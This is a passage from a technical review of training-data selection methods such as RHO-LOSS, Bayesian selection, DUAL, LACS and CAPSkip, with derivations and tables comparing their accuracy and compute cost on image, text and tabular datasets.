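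### Deriving reducible holdout loss

Mindermann and colleagues propose reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS), which aims to pick the candidate that would most reduce the loss on held-out data. Training on every candidate in turn and measuring the result would take far too much computation, so they avoid this by rearranging probabilities.

Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, H the held-out data, and (x, y) a candidate with input x and label y. The probability that a model trained on D gives to y and the held-out labels together is the same whichever comes first:

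p(y | x, D) · p(H | D, x, y) = p(H | D) · p(y | x, D, H).

This assumes that seeing the input x without its label does not change the model's other predictions. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p(H | D, x, y) − log p(H | D) = L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; D, H),

where L(y | x; D) is the loss on the candidate for a model trained on D. The left side is how much the candidate would improve the predictions for the held-out data. The right side needs only two losses on the candidate itself.

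A small example shows why the two sides agree. Suppose two versions of a model, A and B, are equally likely to be right. A gives the held-out label a probability of 0.9 and the candidate's label 0.8, while B gives them 0.1 and 0.2. Learning the candidate's label raises the belief in A to 0.8, which raises the probability of the held-out label from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Learning the held-out label instead raises the belief in A to 0.9, which raises the probability of the candidate's label from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The loss falls by 0.39 nats in both cases.

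In practice, Mindermann and colleagues use the score

L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; H),

the candidate's current loss minus its loss under a second model, trained only on held-out data. They call the second term the irreducible loss. The following losses are invented to show how the score treats different samples.

| Sample | Current loss | Loss under the held-out model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
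| Learnable but not yet learnt | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| Wrong label | 4.50 | 4.60 | −0.10 |
| Ambiguous | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Rare input | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.20 |

Selection by loss would pick the mislabelled sample first and then the rare one. RHO-LOSS subtracts the loss of a model trained on held-out data from the current model's loss, and picks the sample with the largest difference. Here that is the learnable sample, because a model can learn to predict its label from the held-out data. Those data help little with a wrong label or a rare input, so both losses are high and the difference is small.

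### The three approximations

The practical score departs from the derivation in three ways. It uses networks trained by ordinary gradient descent instead of averaging over all plausible parameters, it never updates the held-out model on the training data, and it allows that model to be smaller than the main one. To measure how much these approximations change the ranking of samples, Mindermann and colleagues introduced them one after another on handwritten digits with 10 per cent label noise, and compared each ranking with that of the ensemble described earlier.

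| Approximation added | Rank correlation with the ensemble |
|---|---|
| One network instead of five | 0.75 |
| One gradient step instead of full retraining | 0.76 |
| Held-out model not updated | 0.63 |
| Held-out model with half the hidden units | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.51 means the final score often orders samples differently from the score in the derivation. Some of the difference arises because each model trains on the data it selects, so the models diverge. The test also covers only the first epoch on an easy dataset.

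Keeping the held-out model fixed, rather than updating it on the selected data, gave higher accuracy in longer runs. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise, the fixed version reached 88.6 per cent accuracy and the updated version 86.1 per cent. Mindermann and colleagues give two reasons. If both models train on a bad sample, both losses fall, so the difference between them can stay large and the program may pick the sample again. The data are also selected to suit the main model, and the held-out model became less accurate when it trained on them. On clean CIFAR-10, the updated version was faster at first, reaching 75 per cent accuracy in 24 epochs rather than 30, but it never reached 90 per cent.

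The held-out model can be much weaker than the main model. One with 21 times fewer parameters than the main model sped up training at least as much as a full-sized held-out model, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.5 percentage points below the main model's. A weak model still has a high loss on most wrong labels, which may be enough for the method to work. But it may also have a high loss on difficult samples that only the larger model could learn, and the score would then treat them as noise.

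This might explain why, in *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025), RHO-LOSS reached reasonable accuracy within a few epochs but then barely improved and finished behind other selection methods. Another possible cause is overtraining of the held-out model. That study trained it for 100 epochs, but Mindermann and colleagues found that the version with the lowest validation loss, which usually appears early in training, works best.

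### RHO-LOSS results

Mindermann and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS on seven datasets. Five contain images: QMNIST (an extended MNIST), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and Clothing-1M, which has over a million clothing photographs from the web with noisy labels. The other two are language tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and whether film reviews are positive. The method kept the top 10 per cent of each candidate batch, usually 32 of 320 samples.

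The comparison also includes the fixed entropy subset described earlier, which is the method in the main comparison closest to uncertainty-based downsampling. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. "Noisy" means that 10 per cent of labels were random.

| Dataset | Highest loss | Fixed entropy subset | Uniform | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 55 | 87 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 28 | 48 | 85 | 91 |
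| CIFAR-100 | 42 | 18 | 54 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 4 | 14 | 50 | 60 |
| CINIC-10 | 36 | 39 | 80 | 83 |
| CINIC-10, noisy | 16 | 39 | 78 | 82 |
| Clothing-1M | 65 | 55 | 70 | 72 |

Label noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 62 percentage points with loss selection, but by only 7 with the entropy subset. This is consistent with entropy being less sensitive to wrong labels, but the entropy subset did so badly on clean data that the comparison is weak evidence about downsampling. Loss selection also did far worse than uniform sampling on clean CINIC-10, so label noise is not its only problem.

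Avoiding noise is not enough by itself. Mindermann and colleagues also tried selecting the samples with the lowest irreducible loss. Few of these are mislabelled, but many are samples the model has already learnt. A model trained this way reached only 48 per cent accuracy on Clothing-1M.

Importance weights gave some protection against noise. On noisy CIFAR-10, selection by gradient norm reached 23 per cent accuracy, but sampling by gradient norm with importance weights reached 84 per cent, close to uniform sampling. The weights keep mislabelled samples from gaining a larger share of the average update than they would have under uniform sampling.

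Besides changing labels at random, Mindermann and colleagues swapped labels between easily confused classes of handwritten digits, for example by relabelling half of the 2s as 5s. They also trained on artificial digits with more than one plausible label. Selection by loss and by gradient norm did worse under every kind of noise, while RHO-LOSS continued to perform well.

The CIFAR results in the table somewhat overstate RHO-LOSS's advantage. All methods trained on half of the training set, but RHO-LOSS also used the other half to train its held-out model. In a fairer test, Mindermann and colleagues split the full training set in two, trained a small model on each half and used it to score the other half, so that both RHO-LOSS and uniform sampling could use all the data. RHO-LOSS finished with 92.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 90.8 for uniform sampling, and 68.1 on CIFAR-100, against 67.8.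 The gap in final accuracy nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, but RHO-LOSS still reached 65 per cent there in 87 epochs, against 142 for uniform sampling.

The paper measures speed in epochs, not time. Halving the number of updates would not offset the extra scoring, but the reduction on Clothing-1M was large enough to do so. RHO-LOSS reached 69 per cent accuracy there in 2 epochs, while uniform sampling took 30 epochs. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that RHO-LOSS matched uniform sampling's best accuracy with 2.7 times fewer operations, counting those used to train the held-out model.

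### Bayesian data selection

Deng, Cui and Zhu (2023), in *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection*, start from the same derivation but estimate the held-out term with CLIP instead of a held-out model. CLIP was trained on a huge number of captioned images and can classify images without further training. They also replace the single main model with a range of plausible ones by treating its last-layer parameters as uncertain. Sampling only the last layer takes little computation because the rest of the network runs once.

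The exact held-out term is still too hard to compute, so Deng and colleagues use a lower bound on its log-probability. Let M be the loss of the sampled models' average prediction, A the average of their individual losses, and Z the loss of CLIP's prediction. The score is then M − α · A − (1 − α) · Z, with α between 0 and 1. It can also be written as

(1 − α) · (M − Z) − α · (A − M).

The first part is the RHO-LOSS score with CLIP as the held-out model. The second part penalises disagreement between the sampled models, because A equals M when they all give the label the same probability and exceeds M otherwise. Suppose two sampled models give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, CLIP gives it 0.8, and α is 0.3. The score is then 0.18. If both models instead give the label 0.5, the average prediction is the same but the score rises to 0.33. BALD would rank these two cases in the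 opposite order, so calling the method "Bayesian" does not mean that it favours epistemic uncertainty.

On CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent label noise, the method matched RHO-LOSS's accuracy of 91 per cent and reached 85 per cent in 47 epochs, compared with 49 for RHO-LOSS. The gain was larger on clean CIFAR-100, where the method reached 52.5 per cent in 53 epochs, compared with 77 for RHO-LOSS. The new score needed 52 epochs when the original held-out model replaced CLIP, so CLIP was not the reason for the gain.

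The largest difference was on WebVision, a noisy and unbalanced collection of web images. On its first 100 classes, uniform sampling reached 27 per cent accuracy, RHO-LOSS 42 per cent and the Bayesian method 60 per cent. Deng and colleagues did not repeat the swap of held-out models on WebVision, so some of that gain may come from what CLIP had already learned about web images. They warn that the method may fail on tasks where CLIP performs poorly, which could include specialised medical images. An epoch on CIFAR-100 took 14 seconds with uniform sampling, 18 with RHO-LOSS and 21 with the Bayesian method.

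### DUAL

A held-out model is one way to recognise noise. Another is to watch how predictions change during training, as Active Bias does. Cho, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, use such a history to prune a dataset once. Their score, DUAL, takes the probability that the model gave to the true label in each of ten consecutive epochs and computes

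(1 − m) · s,

where m is the average of those probabilities and s their standard deviation. The final score is the average over all such windows in the first part of training.

The factor s measures uncertainty, and 1 − m measures difficulty. Using s alone works badly early in training because the model learns easy samples first, so their probabilities change first. If one sample's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's from 0.1 to 0.5 at the same pace, both have the same s. Their average probabilities, m, are 0.7 and 0.3, so DUAL scores the harder sample 2.3 times as high. This lets Cho and colleagues stop the scoring run after 30 of 200 epochs on CIFAR.

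DUAL also filters out many wrong labels. Early in training, the model assigns a wrong label a low and steady probability, so s is small. Later, as the model memorises the label, that probability rises and the sample looks uncertain. In a test on CIFAR-100 with 20 per cent wrong labels, nearly all of the first 10 per cent of samples that DUAL removed had wrong labels. Training on the rest gave higher accuracy than training on the full noisy dataset, and this held with up to 70 per cent of the data removed.

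Keeping only the highest-scoring samples did worse than random selection when the subset was small. With 10 per cent of clean CIFAR-10, DUAL reached 55 per cent accuracy and random selection 84 per cent. Cho and colleagues raised DUAL to 87 per cent by drawing samples at random, with probabilities that favour easier samples as the subset shrinks. The same rule raised EL2N, a score for the size of the model's error, from 39 to 87 per cent, so the sampling rule seems to matter more than the score in very small subsets.

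The paper also gives results for selecting samples by their entropy, measured at the end of a full training run. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, entropy did about as well as random selection when 70 per cent of the data was kept (72.3 against 72.2 per cent accuracy), but far worse when 10 per cent was kept (39.0 against 52.3). The CIFAR-100 figures for entropy are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for another method in the same table, including the standard deviations.

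### Newer tests with wrong labels

Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, prove when a score will pick too many wrong labels. Let a be the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled sample scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. If a program keeps the top fraction k of a dataset and

a ≥ 1 − k · (1 − k),

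then the kept samples contain at least as large a share of wrong labels as the whole dataset. For k = 0.25, the threshold is about 0.81. In one test on CIFAR-10, 25 per cent of the labels were wrong and a was 0.93 for the loss of a briefly trained network. Of the quarter with the highest losses, 77 per cent had wrong labels.

The theorem also covers entropy, but it is inconclusive when labels change at random. As long as the model has not memorised the wrong labels, its entropy is unrelated to which labels changed, so a should be near 0.5. The kept samples would then contain about the same share of wrong labels as the dataset. Entropy does worse when the mistakes come from human labellers, because people tend to mislabel the images that a model also finds hard.

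Horváth and colleagues propose two scores based on how much three small networks disagree. Each network ranks all samples by loss, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. A mislabelled sample ranks near 1 in every network, while the rank of a sample near the decision boundary varies between networks. One score is the variance of a sample's three ranks. The other is r · (1 − r), where r is the average rank, so the easiest and hardest samples both score low. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on a quarter of the data. "Targeted" noise means that the researchers mislabelled the samples with the largest gradients.

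| Selection rule | No noise | 10% random noise | 25% targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8 | 81.8 | 74.7 |
| EL2N | 83.6 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Variance of ranks | 87.3 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| r · (1 − r) | 86.4 | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| Largest margin for the given label | 80.6 | 82.9 | 79.7 |

The method in the bottom row selects samples where the model's prediction clearly matches the label. Only 0.1 per cent of these samples had wrong labels under targeted noise, but they were too easy, so accuracy was 6 points lower than with r · (1 − r). Mindermann and colleagues found the same when selecting samples with the lowest irreducible loss.

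Disagreement between networks has to be measured in ranks to limit how many mislabelled samples are selected. If three networks have losses of 8, 10 and 12 on a mislabelled sample, the variance of the losses is large even though the sample ranks among the hardest for all three. Selecting samples by the variance of the losses gave a subset with 53 per cent wrong labels, compared with 7 per cent for the variance of the ranks.

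The rank scores are less useful when labels are ambiguous. On Food-101, a collection of food photographs whose classes are easy to confuse, selecting half the data by variance of ranks reached 82.9 per cent, compared with 82.7 for random selection and 74.2 for EL2N. These experiments also don't test whether selection saves computation, because training on the subset took as many updates as training on the full dataset.

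A second experiment set sampling probabilities by the variance of ranks and used importance weights. With 25 per cent targeted label noise, accuracy rose from 74.9 to 84.5 per cent, and the share of wrong labels that the model memorised fell from 94 to 15 per cent. Horváth and colleagues suggest that memorising depends on how often a wrong label appears, and that the model forgets a rare large update towards it. If so, importance-weighted sampling can change the final model a great deal even though it is unbiased. With gradient norms as scores, the same sampler ended at 10 per cent accuracy, which is chance level. It also did worse than uniform sampling with the RHO-LOSS score, but the published RHO-LOSS method uses neither random draws nor importance weights.

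Loss-based downsampling can match training on the full dataset even when many labels are wrong. In *Beyond Loss Values*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on CIFAR-100 with human-annotated labels, many of which were wrong. Training on every sample reached 56.1 per cent accuracy, and InfoBatch, a loss-based method, reached 56.0 per cent with about half of the samples dropped. Replacing InfoBatch's loss score with one from a method called AlignPrune raised accuracy to 60.7 per cent. AlignPrune scores each sample by the correlation between its recent losses and the average losses on a small clean reference set. Losses on correctly labelled samples tend to fall together, while losses on mislabelled samples follow a different course.

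When labels are noisy, part of the benefit of such methods may come from training less. When the researchers randomised half of the labels and dropped about 70 per cent of the samples in each epoch, random dropping reached 62.7 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent for training on everything. InfoBatch reached 63.6 per cent, and 64.7 per cent with AlignPrune. Someone who compared these methods only with full training would have attributed the whole gain to the scores.

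### Rare classes and minority groups

The features that help a score rank noisy samples low can also make it rank samples from rare classes low. To test this for RHO-LOSS, Mindermann and colleagues kept all images from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and 6 per cent of the images from the other 80, so those 20 classes supplied four fifths of the data. Selection by loss and by gradient norm picked more images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did, while RHO-LOSS picked somewhat fewer.

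The method gives rare classes low priority because it aims to reduce the average loss on held-out data from the same source. Each rare class makes up only about 0.24 per cent of the data, compared with about 4 per cent for each common class, so learning a rare class does little to reduce that average. The held-out model has also seen few images of the rare classes, so its loss on them (the irreducible loss) is high, which makes them hard to distinguish from noise. The test measured which samples the method picked, not how accurate the model became on the rare classes.

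If the rare samples come from a minority group, a method can improve average accuracy while the model gets worse for that group. Mindermann and colleagues say that selection might also favour a minority group, because the model learns the majority faster. They suggest using a held-out set in which every group has equal weight. The results of Deng and colleagues are consistent with that suggestion. When the largest class of CIFAR-10 had 100 times as many training images as the smallest, accuracy on a balanced test set was 56 per cent for uniform sampling, 62 for RHO-LOSS and 68 for the Bayesian method. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of RHO-LOSS partly to the unbalanced held-out data.

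Scores based on prediction history carry a similar risk. *DRoP* (2024) examined Dynamic Uncertainty, which uses the standard deviation s without DUAL's difficulty factor. Dynamic Uncertainty removed more samples from classes on which the model was already less accurate, and removed some CIFAR-100 classes entirely, while average accuracy remained good. A likely reason is that samples from a hard class behave like mislabelled ones, because the probability of their true label stays low and steady. Selection by entropy can also miss rare classes, because it skips a rare animal that the model confidently mistakes for a common one.

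*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) decides how many samples to keep from each class before choosing among them. The number for each class is proportional to the square root of the product of two quantities, the class's share of the data and the total loss on its selected samples in the previous epoch. If a rare class has 10 per cent of the data and a total loss of 100, and a common class has 90 per cent and a total loss of 90, the rare class makes up 26 per cent of the samples kept. Within each class, RCAP favours samples with high loss, and it caps the loss to limit the effect of wrong labels.

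The hardest test of RCAP was iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in 13 broad classes with between 381 and 196,613 images each. Training on all the data gave 69.7 per cent accuracy on the worst class. With 10 per cent of the data in each epoch, RCAP reached 68.5 per cent and InfoBatch 5.5 per cent. Random selection reached at most 3.4 per cent, so it is not a safe choice for rare classes either.

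Hassan and colleagues also tested UCB, an older method that combines uncertainty with a bonus for exploring other samples. On iNaturalist, its accuracy on the worst class was zero however much of the data was kept. Its average class accuracy was 7.7 per cent, or one in 13, which is what a model would get by giving every photograph the same label. Training had evidently collapsed, so this does not show how a working uncertainty method treats rare classes. On the balanced CIFAR-10, UCB matched random selection on the worst class when half the data was kept (90 per cent), but fell behind when a tenth was kept (73 per cent against about 80).

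RCAP protects only groups that have their own label. If one class contains photographs of people with different skin tones, RCAP could still drop most photographs of people with the less common skin tones, and accuracy by class would not show it.

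## Does it give better accuracy for the same computing cost?

In the most strictly controlled comparisons, selecting samples has mostly given about the same accuracy as ordinary training for the same amount of computation. A few experiments found small gains, and others found losses. Earlier papers reported larger speed-ups, often from comparisons that put ordinary training at a disadvantage.

### What a fair comparison needs

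A fair comparison gives every method the same budget and judges the models when it runs out. Counting updates is not enough, because an update usually takes longer with selection. Counting arithmetic operations ignores the time a computer spends moving data through memory. Measured time includes everything, but it varies between machines. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour et al.) therefore measures the average time per update on one reference machine and multiplies it by the number of updates, even if the training ran on a different machine.

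The learning-rate schedule can easily distort the comparison. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards zero by the end of training, and models tend to reach their best accuracy only then. Suppose 100 epochs take ten hours with ordinary training and six with a selective method. After six hours, the selective model has completed its schedule, but the ordinary model is only at epoch 60 and its learning rate is still high. The selective model looks better, though an ordinary run with its schedule shortened to six hours might have matched it. Kaddour and colleagues found this problem in several of the papers they examined, including the one that introduced Selective-Backprop.

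A comparison also needs a control that selects samples at random. Without one, an effect of smaller batches or fewer updates can be mistaken for an effect of the uncertainty score. Random selection needs no scoring pass, so it uses less computation if both methods keep the same number of samples. With equal computation, it could train on more samples.

Finally, a fair comparison gives each method the same amount of tuning. Choi describes an early test of CAPSkip, the method that limits the combined gradient of the dropped samples. It seemed to reach a target accuracy on validation data in 30 per cent less time than ordinary training. On test data, the saving was about 2 per cent, well within the variation between runs. Choi had tuned both methods on the same validation data, but had tried 19 configurations of CAPSkip and 7 of ordinary training.

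### Early reports of faster training

Recency Bias is one of the few methods in these comparisons that selects samples by uncertainty without using labels, and it needs no scoring pass. *Carpe Diem*, the 2020 paper that introduced it, reports that it reduced test error by up to 20.97 per cent in a fixed training time.

That figure compares Recency Bias with Active Bias on MNIST. The error was 0.49 per cent with Recency Bias and 0.62 per cent with Active Bias, a difference of 13 of the 10,000 test images. In the same set of runs, Recency Bias reduced the error by between 3 and 10 per cent relative to uniform sampling.

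| Test error (%), DenseNet with momentum | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.53 | 7.33 | 27.95 |
| Selection by loss rank | 0.51 | 7.00 | 28.39 |
| Active Bias | 0.62 | 7.07 | 27.87 |
| Recency Bias | 0.49 | 6.60 | 27.05 |

This comparison is fairer than many later ones because all four methods ran for 40,000 updates of the same size and completed the same learning-rate schedule. Recency Bias also beat uniform sampling by 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points on the two CIFAR datasets with a second network, a ResNet.

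The paper reports the lowest test error reached during training, which is usually lower than the error at the end. The researchers also chose the window length and selection pressure by comparing test errors on the CIFAR datasets. Both practices tend to lower the reported errors, but the second helps only Recency Bias, so its gains on CIFAR may be somewhat smaller than they look.

The paper's largest claimed time saving, 59 per cent, also comes from a comparison with Active Bias. Compared with uniform sampling, Recency Bias saved about 25 per cent of the time when fine-tuning a pre-trained network on photographs of indoor scenes and Japanese food. This saving is based on how long Recency Bias took to match the lowest error that uniform sampling reached. If uniform sampling's error curve is nearly flat, its lowest point can come late by chance, which exaggerates the saving. On the indoor scenes,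 the lowest error was 28.85 per cent with uniform sampling and 28.02 per cent with Recency Bias, a difference of about 11 test images.

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues reported larger savings for Selective-Backprop, which selects samples by loss. The speed-ups in the table are for the time taken to reach 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 times the final error of ordinary training. SVHN is a collection of about 600,000 photographs of house-number digits.

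| Dataset | Final error of ordinary training | Speed-up to 1.1 times that error | To 1.2 times | To 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.96% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.21% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SVHN | 1.72% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Selective-Backprop's well-known 3.5-times speed-up was measured in reaching an error of 2.4 per cent on SVHN, although ordinary training eventually reached 1.7 per cent. One of the paper's CIFAR-100 figures conflicts with its text, because according to the text Selective-Backprop never came within 10 per cent of ordinary training's error in the time allowed.

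On SVHN, the method kept a quarter of the samples and ran them through the model twice. By the earlier formula, this makes an epoch about 1.7 times as fast, so a speed-up of 3.4 means the method also needed only about half as many epochs. Redundant data could explain this, because SVHN has twelve times as many training images as CIFAR-10 for the same number of classes. The learning-rate schedule may also have contributed, because ordinary training reached the target partway through its schedule.

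Jiang and colleagues also tried a schedule that lowered the learning rate earlier, then compared the time and error of all their runs. Selective-Backprop and its variant with reused losses gave most of the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and just under half of them on CIFAR-100. With a large time budget, ordinary training reached the lowest error. Selective-Backprop is therefore more useful for getting a reasonable model quickly than for getting the best possible model.

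### BERT with a fixed time budget

In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues tested Selective-Backprop and RHO-LOSS, which both select samples by scores based on loss, not uncertainty. They trained BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card. They tuned every method and fitted its learning-rate schedule to the time budget.

They then fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and averaged its scores. The last column shows results from a separate 12-hour test that didn't count the time spent selecting samples, so every method made as many updates as ordinary training.

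| GLUE score | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours, free selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| Selective-Backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| RHO-LOSS | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 77.2 |

After six hours, both selective methods were more than a point behind ordinary training. After 24 hours, the gaps were 0.4 and 0.5 points, smaller than the standard deviation of 1.1 across the three runs of ordinary training. The difference in loss on held-out text was clearer. After 24 hours, the loss was 2.10 for ordinary training, 2.18 for Selective-Backprop and 2.16 for RHO-LOSS, with standard deviations of 0.02 or less.

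A comparison that ignored the time spent selecting samples helps to explain why the two methods did worse than ordinary training. Selective-Backprop kept about half of its candidates, and its updates took 1.7 times as long as ordinary ones. RHO-LOSS kept one in ten, and its updates took 5.3 times as long, somewhat more than the 4.3 times expected from a simple operation count. With this extra time ignored, Selective-Backprop matched ordinary training, while RHO-LOSS reached a slightly lower held-out loss (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower GLUE score. The selected samples were therefore not much more useful than random ones, so even a very fast scoring method would have gained little.

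The main comparison already gave RHO-LOSS an advantage, because it didn't count the compute used for the held-out model. Results were similar on two other text collections, where neither method achieved a lower held-out loss than ordinary training.

These runs used less than one epoch of web text, so the model never saw the same sample twice. Selection could skip text similar to what the model had already learnt, but it had no repeated passes over learnt samples to skip, and those make up much of image training. This makes the experiment a harder test for selection than training for 50 or 200 epochs on CIFAR.

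### LACS on images

Choi tested two new methods in November 2026. LACS is the more relevant to uncertainty-based downsampling, because it drops the samples the model is most confident about, without using their labels. Choi compared it with other methods by training a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. RS2 is a control that trains on a new random subset in each epoch. The table gives averages over three runs, with sample counts in millions.

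| Method | Accuracy (%) | Backward samples | Extra forward samples | Updates | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.82 | 2.50 | 0 | 19,500 | 313 |
| LACS | 89.77 | 1.78 | 2.50 | 19,500 | 397 |
| InfoBatch, tuned for accuracy | 89.75 | 2.03 | 0 | 15,893 | 272 |
| InfoBatch, same backward samples as LACS | 89.06 | 1.78 | 0 | 13,876 | 245 |
| Selective-Backprop | 89.55 | 1.80 | 2.45 | 14,047 | – |
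| RS2 | 88.90 | 1.78 | 0 | 13,900 | – |

LACS ran the backward pass on 29 per cent fewer samples than ordinary training and was 0.05 percentage points less accurate, a difference of four of the 8,000 test images. But it took 27 per cent longer. It ran a second forward pass on the samples it kept, so it would have saved arithmetic only by keeping fewer than two thirds of them, and it kept 71 per cent. Choi estimates that LACS used about 4.5 per cent more arithmetic. Selecting samples and handling smaller batches probably account for some of the remaining delay.

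If LACS could reuse the activations from its scoring pass, its operation count would fall to about 81 per cent of that of ordinary training. Choi did not test LACS this way, but the CAPSkip experiments show that reusing activations can work.

InfoBatch, which drops low-loss samples before the forward pass, cut training time by 13 per cent with almost no change in average accuracy. With fewer samples, it cut the time by 22 per cent, but accuracy fell by about three quarters of a point. The experiment doesn't include ordinary runs shortened to those times, so it can't show whether InfoBatch is more accurate than ordinary training for the same time.

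The accuracies in the table also depend on both the choice of samples and the number of updates. LACS made 19,500 updates because it makes one after every candidate batch, even if it keeps only some of the samples. InfoBatch, Selective-Backprop and RS2 collect full batches before each update, so they made about 14,000 to 16,000. Choi therefore ran a second experiment with nearly equal numbers of updates and repeated it five times. The last column is an estimate from the two-to-one rule for backward and forward passes.

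| Method | Accuracy (%) | Share of samples in the backward pass | Updates | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, batches of 128 | 89.66 | 100% | 19,500 | 1.00 |
| LACS | 89.95 | 71% | 19,500 | 1.04 |
| Ordinary training, batches of 91 | 88.95 | 72% | 19,764 | 0.72 |
| Random dropping | 88.77 | 69% | 19,500 | 0.69 |

LACS was 1.2 points more accurate than random dropping (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 1.7) and was ahead in all five runs. This is good evidence that the model learns more from uncertain samples than from the same number of random ones. The choice of samples may not explain the whole gain, because LACS also gives more weight to the kept samples that the model is less confident about.

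This doesn't show that LACS is a better use of computation, because random dropping used about a third less in this estimate. The fairest comparison at equal computation is with ordinary training on full batches. LACS was 0.3 points ahead, but the interval runs from 0.4 points behind to 1.0 ahead. The benefit of choosing better samples roughly offset the extra computation needed to find them.

The recorded times add some doubt because they are inconsistent. In this second experiment, LACS took 280 seconds and ordinary training took 289, but in the first, LACS was much slower than ordinary training. The two experiments used the same recipe on different machines, and Choi does not explain the discrepancy.

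On CIFAR-100, LACS kept 87 per cent of the samples and reached 62.2 per cent accuracy in 264 seconds, while ordinary training reached 62.4 per cent in 203 seconds. LACS was about one percentage point more accurate than RS2, but RS2 took 179 seconds.

Choi also tested a version of LACS that uses the labels and drops only samples the model has classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 it reached 90.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.7 for LACS and 89.3 for InfoBatch with about as many backward samples. It clearly beat InfoBatch in all three runs, but took 226 seconds compared with InfoBatch's 139. Only about 2 per cent of the samples that LACS dropped were ones the model had classified confidently but wrongly, so ignoring the labels probably reduced accuracy only slightly on this dataset.

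### LACS in boosting

Selection is easier to justify when scoring the samples adds little computation to training, as in boosting. Boosting trains a series of small models, each trained mainly to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and combines their predictions. It already keeps the combined predictions up to date, so LACS can use them to choose the training samples for the next small model.

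Choi tested LACS on 14 tabular datasets, such as credit records. With one type of small model, average error fell from 23.36 per cent with ordinary boosting to 22.96 per cent with LACS, and the interval for the improvement runs from 0.08 to 0.72 points. Selecting the same number of samples at random gave an average error of 23.58 per cent and did worse than LACS on 13 of the 14 datasets. Selection can therefore improve accuracy, though more than half of the average gain over ordinary boosting came from two datasets. With small neural networks instead, the comparison with ordinary boosting was inconclusive.

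The saving is harder to judge because it depends on when boosting stops. Over complete runs, LACS used about 30 per cent fewer samples than ordinary boosting. In practice, people stop boosting when validation accuracy is highest, and the two methods often reached that point at different rounds. Up to those points, LACS used an average of 6 per cent fewer samples per run.

A related rule with a fixed confidence threshold did slightly better than GOSS, a common sampling method for boosted decision trees that favours samples with large gradients. With the same number of samples in each round, the rule's average error was 20.27 per cent, compared with 20.61 per cent for GOSS.

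LACS saved time most clearly in boosting with support-vector machines, a type of classifier that is slow to train on many samples. On a credit dataset, it cut the number of samples by 29 per cent and the total time by 37 per cent, from 3,400 to 2,136 seconds, while error fell from 24.9 to 24.7 per cent. This was a single run, but in repeat tests where all methods ran for a similar number of rounds, the saving was between 30 and 71 per cent.

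Most of that saving comes from training on fewer samples, regardless of which ones are chosen. On the credit dataset, randomly selecting the same number of samples was even faster than LACS, but its error was higher. In the repeat tests, LACS was not consistently faster than random selection.

### CAPSkip and its controls

CAPSkip uses the labels and drops only correctly classified samples, so it is not an uncertainty method in the sense used here. Its experiments are still useful because Choi compared it with ordinary training runs that took the same amount of time, and used an implementation that reduces computation in the backward pass. In the main test, Choi fine-tuned DeiT-S, an image model pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100.

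Ordinary fine-tuning for 103 epochs took 1,541 seconds. CAPSkip ran the backward pass on about 35 per cent of the samples and finished the same number of epochs in 57.6 per cent of the time. Choi then ran ordinary fine-tuning for only 59 epochs, with the learning-rate schedule shortened to match.

| Method | Epochs | Training time (s) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 103 | 1,541 | 87.25 |
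| Ordinary training | 59 | 883 | 87.00 |
| CAPSkip | 103 | 888 | 87.25 |

At nearly equal time, CAPSkip was 0.25 points more accurate, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.42 over three runs. This gain is small, but ordinary training needed 74 per cent more time to achieve it.

The times in the table cover only the training loop. The complete CAPSkip jobs took 945 to 1,008 seconds, compared with about 912 for the shortened ordinary runs. CAPSkip also needed about 8 per cent more memory to store activations for reuse.

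Choi compared CAPSkip with other methods on the same task. Their running times differed, so Choi measured each method's accuracy against what ordinary training would reach in the same time, estimated by interpolating between ordinary runs of 30, 59, 80 and 103 epochs. CAPSkip came out 0.24 points ahead of ordinary training, almost the same margin as in the direct comparison.

| Method | Time relative to CAPSkip | Points above ordinary training | 95% interval |
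|---|---|---|---|
| CAPSkip | 1.00 | +0.24 | +0.07 to +0.42 |
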